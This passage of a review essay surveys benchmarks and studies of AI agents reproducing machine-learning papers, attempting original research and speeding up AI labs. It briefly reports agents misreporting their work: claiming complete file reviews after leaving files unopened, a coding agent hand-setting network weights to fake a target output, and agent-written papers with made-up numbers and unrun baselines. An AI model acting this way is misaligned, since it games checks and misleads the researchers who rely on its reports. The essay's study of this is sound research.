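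The leading companies' models also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payment service, that were small enough to read in full. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files.

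Claude Fable 5 left at least one file unread in 53 of its 100 runs and explicitly claimed a complete review in 39 of those. The test was generous, since Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed errors the researchers had hidden in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

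A false report has similar consequences whether the agent is reviewing files or reproducing a paper. A researcher who trusts it may build on a baseline that never worked. It is safer to ignore the agent's summary and check the record of what it ran. RECLAIM's auditor and the separate checking program that Hans and Bilionis gave their agent both do this.

### What the successful attempts did

Agents ran the authors' own main program in 58 of the 73 successes (79%) and 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). Much of this gap arises because papers without code have no such program to run. Excluding attempts on those papers, the figures are about 97% of successes and between 77% and 89% of failures.

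Small trial runs were only somewhat more common in successes (62%) than in failures (49%). A trial run can show that the code doesn't crash, but most of the failures in the table weren't crashes.

Successful agents that had to rebuild part of a method usually checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before using much compute. When they changed the authors' code, they disclosed the change and showed that it didn't affect how the result was measured. These are associations in a fairly small sample, but the reasoning behind them is sound, since a small check can reveal a mistake before it ruins a large run.

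DeepSeek's attempt at LayerNorm Scaling, a method for training language models, shows how much this can matter. The released code converted the method's name to "lns" but checked for "LNS", so the method never switched on. Anyone who ran the code as released would have trained the ordinary model. Before it started training, DeepSeek noticed the mismatch, fixed it and confirmed that the two versions now gave different outputs.

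Its result, a perplexity of 24.93, was within 5% of the published 25.76, and RECLAIM counts it as a reproduction. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) But the ordinary model improved more, from 26.73 in the paper to 25.07, which shrank the method's advantage from 0.97 to 0.14. Each version ran with only one seed, so this doesn't refute the paper, but it gives little support to the more important claim that the method helps.

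### When the paper is at fault

RECLAIM checked that the released files were available, but not that they reproduce the published results. It is therefore unknown whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper caused the 76 faithful runs to miss the tolerance. These runs are a minority of the failures, and counting all of them as successes would raise the success rate only from 18% to 37%.

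The tolerance may explain some of the misses, because 5% is stricter for some measures than for others. An accuracy of 98% is the same result as an error rate of 2%, but anything down to 93.1% counts as a match if the paper reports the accuracy, while only 1.9% to 2.1% counts if it reports the error rate.

An agent that makes no mistakes can still miss the published result if the paper leaves out details. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) had agents reproduce 13 astronomy papers from Nature and found that 11 had at least one ambiguity that allowed more than one reasonable reproduction. Even a careful agent may be unable to tell which version matches the original work.

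How much a missed result matters depends on whether a reproduction has to match the paper's exact numbers or only its conclusions. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents tried to reproduce 72 estimates from a social science study. They reliably reached its main conclusions from the methods section alone, but generally needed the original code to get the exact numbers. Some of RECLAIM's misses may likewise support the claim of the paper being reproduced.

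Having the code doesn't remove the problem if it differs from the paper. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding such mismatches, describes three kinds:

- The code does something different, such as using another formula to normalize the data.
- The code includes an important step that the paper leaves out.
- The paper describes a step that the code leaves out.

Discrepancies between a paper and its code can arise without any carelessness in the experiment. One person may write the code and another the paper, the paper may simplify a step to make it readable, or the code may change after the paper is written. AuditOwl's median of seven discrepancies per paper suggests they are common. An agent that follows the paper and an agent that runs the code can therefore both work correctly and get different numbers.

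Bugs in released code can also make agents miss the published result. The TAMI paper, on predicting links in networks that change over time, reports a result with a setting of 0.9. The released program never passed this value on, so it used 0.5 instead. An agent that trusted the command would have run a different experiment without seeing an error. Muse Spark found the omission by reading the code, and after the fix its five runs averaged 98.90, compared with the published 98.89.

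Agents' own errors can account for only a small share of failures. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* classified the reasons its agents failed to reproduce 420 claims from 20 papers. Problems with the data accounted for 59.8% of the failures, vague descriptions of the analysis for 11.2%, and the agents' own errors for 11.4% (48 claims). Those papers used cancer records that are often unavailable or later revised, so data problems are probably less common in machine learning.

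The benchmark can be at fault too. DeepSeek evaluated the released weights of an object detector called CQ-DINO and got 46.3%, exactly the published score. The auditor still marked the attempt as a failure, because RECLAIM's target described training the model and the agent had only tested it. That seems harsh, because the agent hadn't seen the target's settings and the paper was in the group whose authors had released weights, so agents didn't need to train anything. A few verdicts like this would make the 41% too low.

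### Why CORE-Bench scores are so much higher

The best agents score close to 100% on CORE-Bench, which, like RECLAIM, supplies the code and data. Much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from how they chose their papers. CORE-Bench kept only papers whose code its developers had run successfully, while RECLAIM kept papers whose files were available, whether or not they worked. If a release has a bug like the ones in LayerNorm Scaling and TAMI, CORE-Bench either excludes the paper or accepts whatever the code produces as the right answer. RECLAIM still requires the agent to match the published number.

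RECLAIM's machines used Arm processors, for which some software packages have no ready-made version. These missing packages caused five of MiniMax's eight software failures on papers with everything released. DeepSeek had the same problem and in one case built the missing package itself.

The two benchmarks also tested different models. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Three of its four models have weights anyone can download, and the fourth is Meta's Muse Spark. Each agent tried each paper once. No human attempted the same tasks, so nobody knows what score a skilled researcher would get. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would make their scores too high.

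Current AI can do better than these rates. MiniMax-M2.7 was also tested in *NatureBench*, where it came last of 12 models, matching or beating the published result on 13.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 47.8%, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has agents build parts of AI systems and scores their work against human-built versions. Closed models averaged 1.01 and open-weight models 0.53. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a later version of the model that did best in *RECLAIM*, scored 0.697.

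Newer models also do well when much of the original code is available. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that deletes the central contribution from the code of published computer science papers. Claude Opus 5.5 had five hours per task to write a replacement, and it beat the published version in 28 of 48 cases.

A leading model would therefore probably score well above 41% on RECLAIM's easiest group of papers, but it is less likely to come close to its CORE-Bench score. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced only 14% of the PaperBenchX tasks, even though an expert had completed all of them, and RECLAIM's targets may not all be reachable.

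## Does skill at reproducing papers carry over to original research?

Papers leave out so much that reproducing one takes more than following instructions. To fill in a missing setting, an agent makes a guess, runs an experiment to test it and decides whether the result is convincing. A researcher with a new idea does much the same. If practice at reproduction helps with original research, agents that learn to reproduce papers might later do research of their own.

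Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a company post about an agent called Faraday, argues that papers describe what worked and omit the failed attempts that came before, so an agent has to rediscover some of that work for itself. The agent is named after Michael Faraday, who agreed in 1821 to write a review of electromagnetism and repeated other people's experiments for it. In the process, he made a current-carrying wire move around a magnet, inventing the electric motor.

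Michael Faraday's story shows that reproducing other people's work can lead a person to something new. But he was already a well-known experimentalist, so the story can't show how much of his skill came from reproduction. For AI agents, the best evidence so far comes from training one on reproduction and testing what else it can do.

### Training an agent to reproduce figures

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe Faraday's training in a paper with the same title as the post. They first built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure removed but its caption left in. It has one hour and a seventh of an H200 graphics card to reproduce the figure by running real experiments, and it may not use existing code written for that paper.

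Many of the original experiments would take more than an hour on that hardware, so the agent has to design smaller versions that still test the same claims. This is probably the part of the task closest to original research, because the paper doesn't explain how to do it.

Faraday is a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments and hands all the coding to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which by one estimate is more than a hundred times larger. In one task, a network failed to learn a rhythmic signal, and Codex started setting the network's weights by hand to get the right output. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

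Falck and colleagues trained Faraday with reinforcement learning. It attempts each task eight times, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.5, scores every attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure. The judge has ten minutes to inspect the code, the logs and the plot. The score is the average of five marks, each between 0 and 1: how closely the plot matches the hidden figure, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent was honest.

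Training then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = score − average score of the other seven attempts

An attempt that scores 0.7 when the others average 0.5 has an advantage of 0.2, and training makes the choices in it more likely. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, so that a good decision gets more credit than a routine command. When Falck and colleagues removed these per-step estimates, training collapsed after about 50 updates. The full training took 659 updates of 80 attempts each, or more than 50,000 attempts.

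### A lead over larger models

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of the tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks.

Faraday had trained on the 242 tasks behind the 73%, which makes that result less impressive. At ten tasks per update, it had gone through the whole set about 27 times. The other 68 tasks were new to it, so the 60% is a better guide to its general ability. On those tasks, its average lead was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

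The training clearly made a difference, since the original Qwen model did worst of all with the same scaffold and coding tool. But when Falck and colleagues tried to improve the instructions instead, by having Claude rewrite the prompt for Codex 24 times using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts, the score barely changed.

They also gave Faraday and Claude eight larger tasks, with up to eight hours and eight graphics cards for each. Faraday did better on five, but with one attempt per task, that could easily be luck.

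All these comparisons use the judge that Faraday learned to score well with over 50,000 attempts. Claude and GPT-5.5 had no such practice, so some of Faraday's lead may come from learning what this judge scores highly. Checking this would require people to judge the comparisons.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Falck and colleagues had 19 machine-learning researchers rank attempts at ten tasks, six attempts per task, and compared their rankings with the judge's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Six attempts make 15 pairs, and for each pair two rankings either agree on which attempt is better or disagree:

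τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

| Who is compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in agreement, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge with itself, on a second try | 0.66 | 12.5 |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 9.8 |
| The judge with a person | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| A simpler judge with a person | 0.15 | 8.6 |
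| Coin flips | 0 | 7.5 |

The judge agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. People didn't agree with one another much either, which limits how well any judge could do. But the judge was far more consistent than they were, so its disagreement with them is mostly not random and seems to reflect stable preferences of its own.

This was a hard test because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their judge and the simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people agreed with Faraday's judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance.

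In a second study, people ranked attempts by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which, and put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings. All these attempts came from cases where the judge had put Faraday far ahead. People therefore usually agreed with the judge's clearest verdicts, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

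### Twenty altered papers

Falck and colleagues tested whether Faraday's skill extends beyond reproduction by having Claude write two altered versions of each of ten papers. One version makes the same claim about different data, while the other changes the claim, usually by reversing it. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 altered tasks. They conclude that "in a weak sense" Faraday also innovates better, but caution that they never validated the judge on such tasks.

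A more basic problem with the reversed claims is that the judge could reward an agent for finding conditions in which a false claim looks true. For example, one of the original papers introduced Adam, the optimizer that iTransformer uses, and a figure in it shows that training can become unstable without a certain correction step. The rewritten paper claims that the step is unnecessary. A careful experiment should often contradict that claim, but two of the judge's five marks are for matching the rewritten figure and supporting the rewritten claim. Falck and colleagues say they would still need to develop judges that can recognize a result that doesn't reproduce.

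These tasks wouldn't be original research even with a perfect judge, because the agent gets the question, the method and the expected result from a paper. Half of the ten papers also came from Faraday's training set. The 19 wins suggest that Faraday hasn't simply memorized the published results, but that is a much smaller claim than saying it can innovate.

### Known speedups, with and without hints

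Another way to look for carry-over is to give agents less and less information about the method. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three.

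Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives the agent the code behind one record and asks it to match the next. The agent may get a hint in the form of pseudocode, a written description or a short paper. With no hint at all, it has to find an improvement itself. The score is the share of the speedup it recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is ten minutes, the new one is eight and the agent takes nine, it has recovered half.

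The agents used models from late 2024 and early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with hints, they recovered less than half of the speedup on average. Zhao, Magka and colleagues call automated reproduction "a necessary (but not sufficient) skill" for an agent that does research by itself.

Much newer models have since tried a related task without hints. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the same contest. Here the agents try to reduce the number of training steps, mainly by improving the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model's weights. They had no internet access and started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after more than eight days, which closed most of the gap:

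(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones. According to Prime Intellect, the models mostly had similar ideas and differed in how well they tested them. The best models repeated borderline experiments with several random seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single seed, or because their own code crashed.

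Careful testing is also what makes a good reproduction, so one might expect the same models to do well at both. Three of them also have reproduction scores from Qwen's code-only PaperBench results and from PaperBenchX:

| Model | PaperBench, code only | PaperBenchX | Speedrun gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | 58.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.1% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | 46.8% | 24.6% |

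The three models rank in the same order on PaperBenchX, where agents have to run their work, as in the speedrun. But the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grows from three points on PaperBenchX to 46 in the speedrun. The order on the code-only test is the reverse. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the speedrun column shows each model's best run, so luck plays a part. Still, the comparison gives little support for using a reproduction score, especially a code-only one, to predict how well a model will find improvements.

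### What a published paper gives the agent

An agent that reproduces a paper has three advantages over a researcher with a new idea. Someone has already chosen a question worth asking, the method has worked at least once, and the agent has a published number to aim for.

Knowing that the method works changes what a failed experiment means. Suppose bugs make 40% of an agent's tests of good methods fail, and bad methods always fail. If p is the share of methods that are good, the chance that a method is good despite a failed test is

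0.4p / (0.4p + 1 − p)

For published methods, p might be 95%. The formula then gives an 88% chance that the method works despite the failed attempt, so the agent should look for a mistake in its own work. For new ideas, p might be 10%, which lowers that chance to 4%. The agent then has good reason to try the next idea, but if it always moves on after a failure, it will discard four out of every ten good ideas.

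The numbers are invented, but there is a real example from the speedrun, where Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful change called row normalization because of bugs in its own code. The RECLAIM agents that rewrote a method without checking it had a published number that could reveal the mistake. Original research has no such number to check against, so the same carelessness can make a good idea look bad, and nobody may notice.

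### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers, but not the methods or answers. Researchers had submitted both papers to the NeurIPS conference but had not yet made them public. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data can handle.

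An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for graphics cards. The original authors then reviewed its papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The skills needed for reproduction did carry over. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their graphics cards and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable. Both sets of authors recognized approaches they had considered themselves.

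The agents tested those ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and gave up when the ideas didn't work immediately. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining 110 writing a paper to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

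A reproducing agent can't easily make this mistake, because the published result shows that a solution exists. The agents here also had no number they could use to judge when they were done. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the papers. Those reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

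Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a suitable real dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days without reserving enough for large experiments.

The study covers only two questions. Its reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had six days, compared with months for the original authors. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. But some of the same people built CORE-Bench and reported near-perfect scores on it, so they have published results that favour agents. Bias alone doesn't easily explain the contrast between those scores and these two rejections.

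### Choosing the question as well

Agents that have to choose their own question get even less help. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents only a broad topic, such as computer vision or operating systems. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, making 117 papers that cost about $9 each. An AI reviewer scored the papers from the text alone, and then other AI reviewers scored them again with access to the code and logs as well.

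| Agent | Score from the text | Score with code and logs | Paper doesn't match its own code or results | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

For comparison, the text-only reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to papers that a leading conference had accepted and 5.34 to ones it had rejected. Claude Code's papers fell between the two. But that 0.25-point gap is too small to be much use, and human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52 points. Scores fell for all three agents once reviewers could see the code, but these were different reviewers, who may just have been stricter. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

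They also reran Codex on faster hardware for the topics that needed GPUs. Its score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, so a lack of computing power hadn't been limiting it.

When the researchers checked the papers by hand, they assessed honesty and evidence but deliberately not novelty, so their study is mainly about bad experiments. Many of the failures, such as made-up numbers and planned baselines that were never run, would also ruin a reproduction.

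Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a larger study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and others that examined novelty directly. Agents at 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over 12 weeks. People chose the topics and supplied the hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents were good at checking results. In audits, they recalculated headline findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. One agent turned 156 major criticisms by referees into programs and ran them, and 77 overturned a study's main conclusion.

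They were worse at interpreting results and at finding new ones. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Ahmad and colleagues also compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, with 166 conference papers on the same subject:

| | Agents' studies | Conference papers |
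|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

This comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had passed a selection that favours new ideas and improved scores. A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints that had not been through such a selection. The agents trailed by only 0.39 points out of 10 on novelty and led by about two points on rigour. But the raters were language models that read only the text, and the same project found text-only judges unreliable. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for reproducing results. That fits the rest of the evidence, since the agents did best where the work was most like reproduction.

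*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents research context comparable to what the researchers behind 152 leading conference papers had, and found that the agents often did not make the same key decisions. In original research, a different decision may be just as good, so this is weaker evidence of poor judgment than the two rejected papers are.

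Zhang and colleagues tested models that are no longer the newest, as did Kirgis and colleagues, so current agents may do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but they plan to try it and other newer models on a larger set of papers. *How close is AI to taking my job*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, argues for repeating such tests regularly. Its author suggests giving agents tasks from people's real jobs, starting with the author's own, and checking how much the agents improve.

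### Original results that a computer can score

AI agents have nevertheless produced original results in AI research. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had beaten the then-current human record on the optimizer track, taking 2,930 steps against 2,990. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that Claude Fable wrote the fastest program yet submitted to KernelBench-Mega, a test of code for graphics processors. The program ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimized standard version. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system whose own idea raised a score from 32.84 to 34.69 on matching items across different kinds of data, such as images and text. Claude Opus 5.5 also beat the published code in 28 of Faisal's 48 tests.

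In each case, a program could measure whether the new version was better. The agent had no method to copy, but it had a question and a number to improve, which are two of the three things a paper provides. It could also try many ideas that failed. The speedrun agents made about 10,000 runs to reduce the number of steps by 2%, while having an expert review 10,000 papers to find one good one would be impractical.

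A few results come from human reviewers rather than an automatic score. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one of three papers by a later version of the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. They also report that a system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major language-processing conference, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. These are real successes, but reviewing is unreliable, and a company can submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

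Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, avoids that problem by reporting every run. A coding agent chose its own question, did the study on a laptop and revised the paper, all without research input from people. All five runs produced a paper that AI reviewers judged at or near workshop level. But those reviewers read only the text, and Zhang and colleagues found that such reviewers accept about half of the papers people reject.

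So the clearest original results come from tasks that a computer can score. Agents may be better at such tasks, or success elsewhere may be harder to prove, which would leave good open-ended work out of the record. The two rejected papers support the first explanation, because experts examined them closely and found little of value. Even so, one reviewer was interested in the minor finding that training a model to imitate only the style of a misaligned AI didn't make it misbehave more widely.

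How much the weakness matters depends on how much of AI research consists of improving a number. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what share of the work at leading companies fits that description. If that share is large, agents could contribute a great deal without learning to choose good questions.

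## How much faster would AI research go?

If agents do only part of the work in AI research, the rest limits how much faster the whole can go. Engineers calculate this limit with Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors help a computer less than one might hope, because part of each program has to run in sequence. The formula is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

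where f is the share of the time that the improved part used to take, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole.

Suppose reproduction and similar experimental work take up 30% of a research team's time. In the small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one. If agents sped up all of the team's experimental work by that much, the overall speedup would be

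1 / (0.7 + 0.3/2.11) ≈ 1.19

A project that used to take a year would take about ten months. The next table also shows what happens if agents speed the work up more or take on a larger share of it.

| Share of time that agents speed up | That part 2.11 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.46 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

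With a 30% share, even agents that did the work instantly would make the project only 1.43 times as fast.

The 30% is an assumption, and standard job statistics can't supply a measured figure to replace it. O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists. One is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which Epoch AI considers far too vague for tracking automation. Epoch AI has since listed the tasks in AI research in more detail. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed that companies track how their researchers divide their time, but the software for this still had to be developed.

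### Why the gain could be larger

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. But a researcher whose experiments become ten times cheaper will probably run more of them, including some that weren't worth the trouble before. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about faster computers in 1988. If the team keeps spending 30% of its time on experiments and completes ten times as many, its total output becomes

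0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

times what it was. This is too generous, because it counts every extra experiment as equally valuable, and researchers usually run the most promising ones first. The team's real gain probably lies somewhere between 1.37 and 3.7, depending on how much it learns from the additional experiments.

Agents can also work in parallel, and they often need little attention. This alone can't raise the gain above 1.43, but it lets one person supervise several experiments and get more done in the same time.

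The strongest reply is that the automated share can grow. Raising it from 30% to 90% would speed up research much more than making agents faster at the original 30%. OpenAI shows signs of this. Its researchers attributed a sample of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

As the share grows, though, the remaining work is the hardest to automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. In the example above, making experiments ten times as fast would raise the share of time spent on everything else from 70% to 96%.

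OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If the amount of work stayed the same, a fivefold speedup would require agents to take over at least 80% of it, measured in time. Reproduction and similar experiments probably don't make up that much of the work.

Delegated work also takes time to check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests for help with carrying out research. If checking took 5% of the original project time, the speedup would fall from 1.37 to 1.28.

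Checking may become a bigger job as agents produce more research. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) suggests that AI companies may also need to spend more time on replication and review. Automatic reproduction could take over some of that checking, which would make it more valuable than reproduction's current share of research time suggests.

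### Do chips set the pace?

An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the training run takes as long as before. A laboratory might have enough chips to run ten week-long experiments at once, but only enough researchers to prepare five a week. Agents could double its output. Faster coding wouldn't increase it further, because the chips would always be busy. Running the agents also takes chips, which may leave fewer for the experiments.

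How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists often describe this with the formula

R = (a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is research output, L is labour, including the work of agents, C is computing power, and a is the weight given to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a · C^(1−a).) The next table gives labour and compute equal weight and keeps the amount of compute fixed.

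| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

If σ is close to zero, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips. At 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with a in place of f, so adding researchers can at most double output. When σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, and a laboratory could keep speeding up by adding agents without adding chips.

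Estimates of σ conflict. In a 2025 paper that Chan and colleagues cite, Whitfill and Wu used data from four leading AI companies. Their simpler model suggested that labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily (σ above 1). When they accounted for frontier experiments getting bigger as models grow, they found the opposite. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers still have to run the expensive large experiments.

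OpenAI's September report provides some evidence that chips are scarce. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready for the chips, although any company would try to keep such expensive equipment busy.

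Better labour can get more out of the same chips. A careful researcher finds bugs before starting a long run, stops hopeless runs early and designs smaller tests. Agents already seem to help with some of this. At OpenAI, several teams that hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Agents still have a lot of room to improve here, since those in the RECLAIM benchmark left most of their computing budgets unspent when they failed.

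Chan and colleagues think a shortage of compute could dampen the acceleration but that at least some speedup is plausible, which seems right. Agents can probably speed up research considerably by reducing wasted runs and idle time, but each further gain will be harder without more chips. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Its experimenters ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but its compute supply had also grown a lot, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from agents.

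### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has also measured how often its agents complete the work that researchers give them. Its November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives estimates by how long a task would take a person:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

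*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing complex code to run finished models.

In a similar analysis in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and estimated difficulty by how long the task would take a person. The analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may have raised the success rate because agents tend to do best on work that is easy to check. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

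The 46% applies only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't mean agents can do 46% of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

A simple calculation shows how a success rate translates into time saved. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of p, the average time in hours is

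0.5 + (1 − p) × 3

At a 23% success rate, this comes to 2.8 hours, so delegating saves very little. At 46% it comes to 2.1 hours, or 1.4 times as fast, and at 79% to 1.1 hours, or 2.7 times as fast. The half hour is invented, and the calculation assumes the researcher always notices a failure. Still, it suggests that going from 23% to 46% matters more than it might seem, because at the lower rate the time spent supervising cancels out most of the benefit.

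If tasks like these made up 30% of a project and agents sped them up 1.4 times, the whole project would go about 1.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's other figures measure how much its researchers use agents. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Both figures include work on bad ideas, and researchers interviewed for the report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

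Even so, they seem to find agents very useful. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up in return for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. On the simplest reading, six people with agents are worth ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But this estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade, and people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

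### What Anthropic measured

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to estimate the share of its research that AI does, which is closer to f in Amdahl's law. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

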